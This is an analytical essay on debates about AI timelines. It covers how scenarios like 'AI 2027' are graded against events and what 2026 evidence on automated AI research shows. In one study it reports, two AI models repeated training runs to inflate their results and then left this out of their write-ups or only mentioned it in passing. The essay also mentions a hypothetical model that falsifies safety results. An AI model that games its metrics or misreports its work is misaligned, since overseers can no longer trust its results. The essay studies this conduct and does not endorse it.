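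Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that opponents misidentify their cruxes. AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, calls self-improving AI the key disagreement and is surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a side issue. They reply that they hardly discuss it because they think the limits outside the AI system would remain even if AI did improve itself. So AI Futures Project could win every point in a debate about when AI will automate AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor might still see no reason to change their minds.

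Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. Scott Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to give humans the best possible forecasting ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor think human ability depends on people's tools, including AI, and that forecasters with simple tools are already close to the limit set by chance. They had never claimed that biology sets the limit. They now prefer moderated conversations to written rebuttals, because each side can ask what the other means.

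Comparing stories step by step works only if both people accept that the steps describe possible events. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so they may have no sensible answer to "What happens in the year after superintelligence arrives?"

The *AI 2027* team had already complained that they couldn't get the other side to give a probability and a date for transformative AI. They guessed that the Industrial Revolution analogy might imply a gap of 50 to 100 years, and added that even a crisis 25 to 200 years away would justify some preparation now. They keep asking because, without dates, nobody can tell when the normal-technology view has failed. This doesn't answer the objection about worldviews that Narayanan and Kapoor published later.

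Narayanan and Kapoor do make concrete claims when they think they can. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Their objection is convincing against a detailed story about 2045, but less so against a short conditional one. They could accept for the sake of argument that Agent-3 exists in March 2027, as in *AI 2027*, and use their own four stages to describe the next two years in a hospital, a law firm and a tax office. To avoid predicting the politics of those years, they could write one version in which a government changes its rules and one in which it doesn't. *AI 2027* could be extended to cover the same three places, and readers could compare the results.

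People also disagree about whether critics should have to write scenarios of their own. Kokotajlo has repeatedly invited them to. One defender argues that most people discuss AI's future in generalities, so whoever has supplied the most detail is entitled to ask others for some. He compares it to redecorating a shared room and then hearing complaints from people who never helped. Another commenter replies that someone allergic to the new plants has a valid complaint whether or not they can paint. Pressure to write a whole scenario might also drive away critics who would otherwise point out a real mistake.

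How much a critic should write probably depends on what they claim. Rejecting one event in a scenario calls for a reason and, ideally, a sentence about what they expect instead. But a critic who claims to have a more accurate picture of the next ten years should write down enough of it for others to check.

### How the agreements held up in 2026

One of the shared forecasts in the joint essay was that in early 2029, AI systems "will not be able to independently discover new science". In mathematics and computer science, they did so within a year:

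- In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.
- In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours.
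- In October, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reports that the model had no human input.

The word "independently" is open to some argument. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The October result has drawn no such dispute. Someone could still object that mathematics isn't a science, or that people chose the problems. Neither camp had defined the terms, probably because neither had a reason to challenge a forecast that both believed. A sensible precaution is to have an outsider ask what would count as a failure of each shared forecast.

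It is harder to say which camp the results favour. The *AI 2027* authors should have been less surprised, since they had only barely agreed to the statement about strong AGI that precedes this forecast. But nobody gave probabilities, so an observer can't calculate how far to shift towards either view. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said in 2025 that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't make people more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. This follows from their argument, but it also means that no mathematical result, however impressive, can test their view.

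Another agreement is now doubtful. The authors wrote that before strong AGI, AI won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. AI agents have since worked on research projects for six days with little human help. The essay doesn't define "long periods", so it's unclear whether six days counts.

The agreement about benchmarks and practical work has held up better. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on the regular work of the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The group observes that AI keeps reaching the top of new benchmarks while its economic effects seem to grow more slowly.

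### Two tests of automated research

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI can carry out a whole AI research project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to grade the results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that human researchers had developed and the models had never seen.

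| | Kirgis and colleagues | Owen and Bye |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.6 Sol as a check | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 |
| Resources | Six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments | 3,000 hours of processor time each |
| Measure of success | Grades from the papers' authors | Share of the human method's gain |
| Result | 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections | 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, no improvement for Fable 5 |
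| Accuracy of the write-ups | No hidden or misrepresented results | Inflated results from both models |

In the first experiment, one question was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its internal weights. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. The papers' authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

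The agents then gave up on these ideas too quickly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it wanted could work, which one human reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

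Twelve of the study's coauthors made predictions beforehand, without knowing the research questions. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30%, and ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. Nine of eleven also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix, but the agents resolved all but one of their technical problems. So the coauthors judged the agents' research sense fairly well but underestimated their engineering ability.

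The study has clear weaknesses. It covers two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the submissions. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of its members are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to superintelligence. However, Kirgis and colleagues reran one question with a different model and different software and saw much the same failures. But GPT-5.6 Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

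Epoch AI's experiment is less open to bias because it measures performance. The standard is a human-devised method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have got its small improvement by copying earlier methods. It and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks, a less favourable picture of AI engineering than the first experiment gives.

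AI companies describe more success. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic says full self-improvement hasn't happened yet, but humans now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of research. That figure could be misleading even if it is accurate, since one decision to abandon a failing project may matter more than a hundred about how to continue it.

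The best evidence for the other camp is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

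These findings are compatible. AI can double a company's pace by doing the engineering for human researchers, even if it can't run a good project alone. This is close to the case described by the joint essay's reader, and the camps still interpret it differently. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under a simple version of Amdahl's law, that would mean AI has removed about 41% of the work and left the rest untouched, but the explosion model also predicts a 1.7-fold speedup before larger ones.

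Higher figures would be more informative. Someone who thinks AI can't do the most difficult 30% of research should expect a limit of about 3.3 times the old pace. If research reached five times the old pace with AI, the difficult part would have to be smaller than they thought, and at ten times it could be no more than a tenth of the work. If research stayed near twice the old pace for several years while AI kept improving at engineering, people who expect an explosion would have to explain why.

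In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan launched a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. That would explain how AI could solve famous mathematical problems and still write bad research papers. Measuring progress towards self-improving AI is now first on their research agenda, although in 2025 they said it wasn't a crux for them. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

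*AI as Normal Technology* places itself on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. It says too few people take both seriously. But *AI 2027* could fairly claim to do so, since it explains which groups would adopt AI first and how AI might overcome the obstacles. The chart therefore isn't much help in finding where the two disagree.

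Kapoor and colleagues give a more useful example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while others reply that clinical trials take years however fast AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators and researchers could make the trials faster. Both camps could forecast how many years would pass between an AI company fully automating its research and the average new drug getting from discovery to approval in half the time it takes today. Someone who forecasts two years and someone who forecasts twenty disagree about the limits outside the AI system, even if they expect automated research on the same day.

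## Checking a scenario against events

The joint essay's forecast about AI and new science was hard to grade because neither camp had defined the terms. A scenario contains dozens of such claims, most of them in the middle of a narrative, and people grade them already knowing what happened. Readers who liked the story will interpret its vague sentences more generously than its critics will.

### Deciding in advance what counts

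A fair check starts well before the dates arrive:

1. List the checkable claims in the story's own words, ideally on the day of publication. Have a second person make a separate list.
2. For each claim, fix the deadline, the threshold, the source of the evidence and the person who decides.
3. Separate numbers from descriptions. A number can show how early or late events are, while a description is right, partly right or wrong.
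4. Mark the claims that were already true when the story appeared, or that nearly everyone expected.
5. Mark the decisive steps, and grade them on their own before calculating any average.
6. Allow "nobody knows" as a verdict.

The second list is worth making because it can catch predictions the first one missed. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outsider's grading of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, includes a trial in which an OpenAI model, o3-mini, also searched the text for predictions. The model found two that the human grader had missed, but it merged some predictions and made up deadlines for others.

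Writing down what evidence would change each verdict also helps. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. The grader judged three of the essay's major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

For the invented story, part of the list might look like this:

| Claim | How to judge it | Does the ending need it? |
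|---|---|---|
| In March 2028 a company hands most of its research to its models | An assessor with inside access finds that models do over half the work | Yes, but the date can slip |
| By the end of 2028 it makes a year's progress in a month | Scores on a named index rise 12 times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 | Readers disagree |
| In February 2029 testers find that the newest model falsifies safety results | The company or an outside tester publishes the finding; if nobody looked, no verdict | No, only the model's aims matter |
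| The company keeps the model running | Customers or staff still use it three months after the finding | Yes |

If the first event happens in 2030, the story is two years late but otherwise intact. But if the company withdraws the model, the story is wrong at a decisive step, even if every other event happens on time. Averaging the four rows would count these two errors equally.

### How "What 2026 looks like" fared

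The outsider graded every prediction he could find for 2022 to 2024, early in 2025.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, are addition errors that a commenter noticed.)

Of the predictions, 54% were fully right, which is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo wrote before ChatGPT existed and never expected to come true in every detail. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader thought that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, as Narayanan and Kapoor also concluded. Kokotajlo went through the story in an interview with Clara Collier and mostly agreed (Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

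| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2023, revenue repays training costs within about a year | It did |
| In 2024, the largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | A reader pointed to a 2024 run of about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| In 2025, developers let models work longer before answering instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models and AI agents spread |
| In 2024, the chip shortage starts to ease | It got worse, and most new factories were late |
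| AI propaganda becomes powerful and widespread | Kokotajlo thinks he basically missed this |
| By 2026, political camps use separate internets | Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed |

Kokotajlo has also underestimated how fast society would change. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and he told Collier that the real figure was already in the billions. His social errors were more about what people would do with the technology. In 2021 he saw technology companies use moderation to favour the political left, and he extrapolated from that. The companies then largely stopped, and some changed sides.

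Propaganda is also a good example of when to use the verdict "nobody knows". Kokotajlo thinks the effect may be negligible, or may be as large as he predicted without anyone having noticed, since the people who run bot networks don't publish their results.

A prediction can come true for the wrong reason. In Kokotajlo's scenario, useful assistants appear in 2026 because of a breakthrough in 2025, when developers train language models on games such as Diplomacy. The assistants arrived roughly on time, but an AI had already played Diplomacy well in 2022, and developers trained the new agents on mathematics, programming and web research instead. Someone who graded only the outcome would give the prediction full marks. The cause matters more for finding disagreements, because a critic who rejected the step about games would have been right about that step but wrong to infer that assistants would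 come late.

The outsider's grading also has limits. He spent about an hour on it, relied mainly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. He also multiplied each prediction's correctness (0 to 2) by its difficulty (1 to 5), so a fully correct prediction earns 2 points if it was obvious and 10 if it was prescient. This is better than counting truisms as successes, but a forecaster who gets one long shot in five right and the other four wrong averages 2 points, the same as someone who states only what everyone knows.

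### *AI 2027* at about 65% of the pace

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the first year of their newer scenario, AI 2027, in February 2026. For quantitative predictions, they used a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a scenario has AI reach some level after six months and AI actually takes twelve, the multiplier is 0.5. Overall, they estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

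| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue (OpenBrain's in the story) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI can do with 80% reliability | Two different curves | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |
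| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising from early 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the writers had thought it began |

Scores on the coding test rose by 2.5 points from 72%, while the scenario had them rising by 13. The result for task length has two values because the graph that the team shared in April 2025 mistakenly showed a faster rise than their model implied. Progress was slightly ahead of the model but a third slower than the graph. A grader who had saved the exact prediction on the day of publication would still have had to choose between the model and the graph, but critics could have checked that choice.

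The overall figure depends on what one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged categories of predictions and got 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

As a hypothetical example, if the seven computing forecasts all score 100% and the other eight average 53%, the mean of all 15 is 75%. If computing power is instead one of five equally weighted categories, and the other four average 53%, the result is 62%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower, category-weighted figure because they are mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can measure capability directly. That is a good reason, and the choice also made their own scenario look worse.

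The graders thought most of the story's descriptions were on pace. As it predicted, AI agents that book trips appeared and struggled to find regular users. But the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas the story had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. A reader objected that no single company was clearly in the lead, since each was ahead at something different, and that the graders hadn't said which one they meant. The graders acknowledged that some of the successes were easy. For example, the account of how companies write rules for their models was already true when the story was published.

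One of the scenario's descriptions could not be judged right or wrong. In the scenario, 2025 had no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when a chatbot told a user to die. In reality, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" that year. However, a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and this incident was only partly provoked.

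### Turning a pace into a date

Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the rest of the scenario's timeline to match the measured pace. The scenario appeared in April 2025, and its takeoff lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin after 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and end after 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months.

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%.

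| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as written | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84%, the median of single predictions | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 75%, the July 2026 figure | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65%, the February 2026 figure | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

In February, then, the choice between two reasonable averages moved the start of takeoff by seven months.

AI speeding up only partly explains the July revision. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the badly missed one about the coding test. There is a case for that, because old misses are weaker evidence of the current pace, but it means the rise from 65% is not a clean measure of change. They also wondered whether they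 had chosen the wrong survey for their largest error, on how much the public cares about AI. Perhaps they had, but a grader who reconsiders the test only where the scenario did badly will make the scenario look more accurate than it was.

The descriptions for mid-2026 did worse than those for 2025. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring chips. Lifland and colleagues thought they would have heard if this had happened. The scenario also describes OpenBrain as secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, but Lifland and colleagues judged that the real companies weren't secure even against their own AI agents. A pace multiplier can't capture errors like these, because it measures how quickly predicted events happen, and some may never happen.

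Stretching a story also assumes that everything in it slows down by the same factor. The two graders already doubted this in February, because they expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly later. When they allowed for that, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The bigger problem is that progress in *AI 2027* accelerates, because AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. The date of takeoff therefore depends heavily on one row of the table.

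### The November 2026 reversal

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic which implied that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the overall acceleration as 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

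Lifland and colleagues calculated five days later that AI doesn't speed up progress that much in *AI 2027* until five months after this date. Their forecasting model, last updated in August, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
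|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

(The dates in the first two rows are medians. Lifland and colleagues give January 2029 as the August median of their co-author Brendan Halstead.)

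The third milestone is harder to reach than the first, so the forecasts moved by more than the dates suggest. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The new dates rest on several calculations. A straight-line projection, which assumes that Anthropic's recent pace continues without accelerating, puts the third milestone at the end of 2027 or earlier. Other simple projections gave dates up to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its August model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. Also requiring the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May moved the median later. But these methods all start from the same few facts about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group also published in a hurry and warned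 of possible errors in the modelling.

Someone who had trusted the August model should have found METR's figure harder to believe. Suppose AI is speeding up progress by a factor of either 1.7 or 1.25, and the model gives 1.7 a prior chance of 4%. If METR's evidence is ten times as likely under 1.7 as under 1.25, that chance rises only to 29%. The evidence would have to be about 100 times as likely to raise it to 80%. So Lifland and colleagues must either have thought the evidence very strong or have already doubted their model. The second is plausible, since the 4% came from the model rather than their overall judgement. They looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

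### What readers couldn't see in the average

In February, the research speed-up scored 17%, by far the lowest of any category. A reader who saw only the overall score of 65% couldn't tell that the speed-up, which drives the scenario's takeoff, was so far behind. Nine months later, the speed-up seemed to be ahead of the scenario, while the last published average was still about 75%.

Looking at that row alone wouldn't have been enough, because the 17% was misleading. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the scenario, they overestimated how much AI was already helping researchers. AI Futures Project explains that METR had not yet published the trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The graders then compared their new estimate for the present with their old estimate for the start.

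Suppose a scenario predicts that the speed-up will rise from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year. The writers later decide that it really began at 1.0 and has reached 1.25. Measured from the old starting point, it has risen by 0.05, or 17% of the predicted 0.3. Measured from the corrected one, it has risen by 0.25, or 83%. The level is far behind schedule, but the growth is nearly on schedule. A grader should report both, though growth is the better guide to the next year for a quantity that compounds.

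A quantity can also grow from negligible to decisive between two yearly checks. In surveys at Anthropic, staff estimated that a model from September 2025 sped up their coding 1.25-fold, and that one that came into use at most seven months later sped it up 4-fold. Staff probably exaggerate, but the increase is still large unless they exaggerated much more the second time. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

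A grader has to be clear, too, about which speed-up a number describes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers have to become for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast.
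2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so after some months at the higher pace they need more help just to maintain it, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12-fold. So a tenfold speed-up of researchers and a twofold speed-up of progress can describe the same company in the same month. If a scenario gives one and the grader measures the other, the comparison is worthless. The five-month lead also depends on such a conversion. *AI 2027* states its multipliers for algorithms alone, and if algorithms make up half of progress, a 1.7-fold overall speed-up means that they improve 2.4 times as fast. That falls between the scenario's figures of 1.9 for the end of 2026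 and 3 for January 2027, so this cruder method gives a lead of about two months.

Outsiders also lacked the data. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and was otherwise unchanged. The internal models ruled that out. Even well-informed outsiders were surprised. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR also thinks it plausible that models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). The published pace of *AI 2027* rose to 75% that same month.

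An older forecast failed in a similar way. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Cotra's earlier model of when transformative AI would arrive. The model was close on companies' willingness to spend and on the price of computing power. But it assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. That error was enough to make the forecast wrong, even though the model's inputs would have scored fairly well on average.

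### How far to trust METR's estimate

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. They are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. They are much less sure how much of it AI caused, and think other causes probably mattered in late 2025.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The table shows what several values imply about AI's contribution, for METR's guess of 80% and for 50%.

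| Overall pace | If AI caused 80% of the gain | If AI caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low, but no surprise to METR) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (high, but no surprise to METR) | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The first row is within what Greenblatt had already expected. AI would be ahead of *AI 2027* at the central estimate and far ahead in the last row. METR's range is therefore consistent both with AI progressing roughly as forecast and with takeoff having begun.

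The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks AI improves at fastest. AP (2026) reported without this caveat that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, and many readers will have taken this to include research judgement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its estimate of AI R&D acceleration, the decisive quantity, is still the best available, because everyone else was guessing from public models. The estimate justifies a large change in a forecast, but a critic could reasonably ask for a second assessment at another company.

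### Who should do the grading

Writers who check their own scenario know what they meant, which helps them interpret ambiguous sentences but also lets them choose the more favourable meaning. Lifland and Kokotajlo handled this fairly well. They published their spreadsheet, preferred the less flattering average and disclosed the error in their graph. But they still chose the measures, the weights and the later changes, and they run an organisation whose reputation depends partly on the result.

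Independent graders sometimes reach similar answers. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, judged the mid-2025 predictions largely correct and put reality about one month behind the scenario. Events moving at 65% of the scenario's pace would fall about two months behind in the first six, so the two assessments differ by only a few weeks.

Outsiders have their own leanings, and those who volunteer tend to be people who already take such scenarios seriously. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies test influential forecasting models and compare their predictions with what happens. They note that the field has few resolved forecasts for judging anyone's record. A simpler check for a scenario would be to have one person from each camp grade the same list of claims separately, then publish every claim on which they differ. The two would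 probably agree about revenue. If they disagree about whether AI agents have "transformed" programming, either the claim is badly worded or they really do see the present differently.

### Stories that change what happens

Another weakness of AI forecasting that Sarma and colleagues list is that forecasts shape what they predict. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues tried to do this by using their new dates to call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. The forecast would have served its purpose if companies paused and the milestones therefore didn't arrive in 2027.

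Since August the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. That is clearer than before, when some forecasters allowed for government intervention and others didn't. But if a government slows AI down, even slightly, nobody can show that the forecast was wrong. It helps to add claims that can still be checked after a slowdown, such as how much a model of a given ability speeds up research.

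A scenario's influence can also make a bad outcome more likely. For example, Richard Ngo objects that *AI 2040* reinforces the idea of a race with China.

Suppose the government reads the invented story about the lying model in 2027 and requires companies to report such findings. In 2029 the testers report one, and the company has to withdraw its model. The 1% reader says she always expected governments to step in. The writer replies that this government stepped in because of his story. Both could be right, and grading that sentence "wrong" doesn't settle their disagreement. A grader can check whether officials cited the story when they wrote the rule, and what companies did in countries without such a rule. It is even better to ask both people beforehand what they expect to happen if nobody acts on the warning.

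### Good beginnings and uncertain endings

Collier told Kokotajlo that the success of his 2021 story made her more nervous about *AI 2027*, and asked how much it should change her mind. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he answered. *AI 2027* is easier to get right than the 2021 story because it covers fewer years, but harder because it covers more technological changes, including new ways for AI to learn and the intelligence explosion.

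An accurate early prediction favours one person's view over another's only if the two gave it different probabilities. Suppose someone who believes the whole failure story gave its first year an 80% chance of being broadly right, and someone who rejects the ending gave it 70%. If the year goes as written, the odds that the believer is right rise by a factor of 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14. An observer who gave the believer a 50% chance of being right should move to 53%.

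The same benchmark score can also support different conclusions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is far off if they think the scores mean little. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI start-up, so no result on those benchmarks would settle their disagreement.

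Readers also can't grade claims about alignment the way they grade claims about revenue. Another reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that the prediction "the model was aligned" can't be shown false until something goes badly wrong. *AI 2027* dates two of its decisive steps, the switch to unreadable reasoning and the vote on Agent-4, to March and October 2027. Anyone who wants to learn from these steps should decide now what counts as readable reasoning in a company's internal models and which outsiders will be allowed to inspect them.
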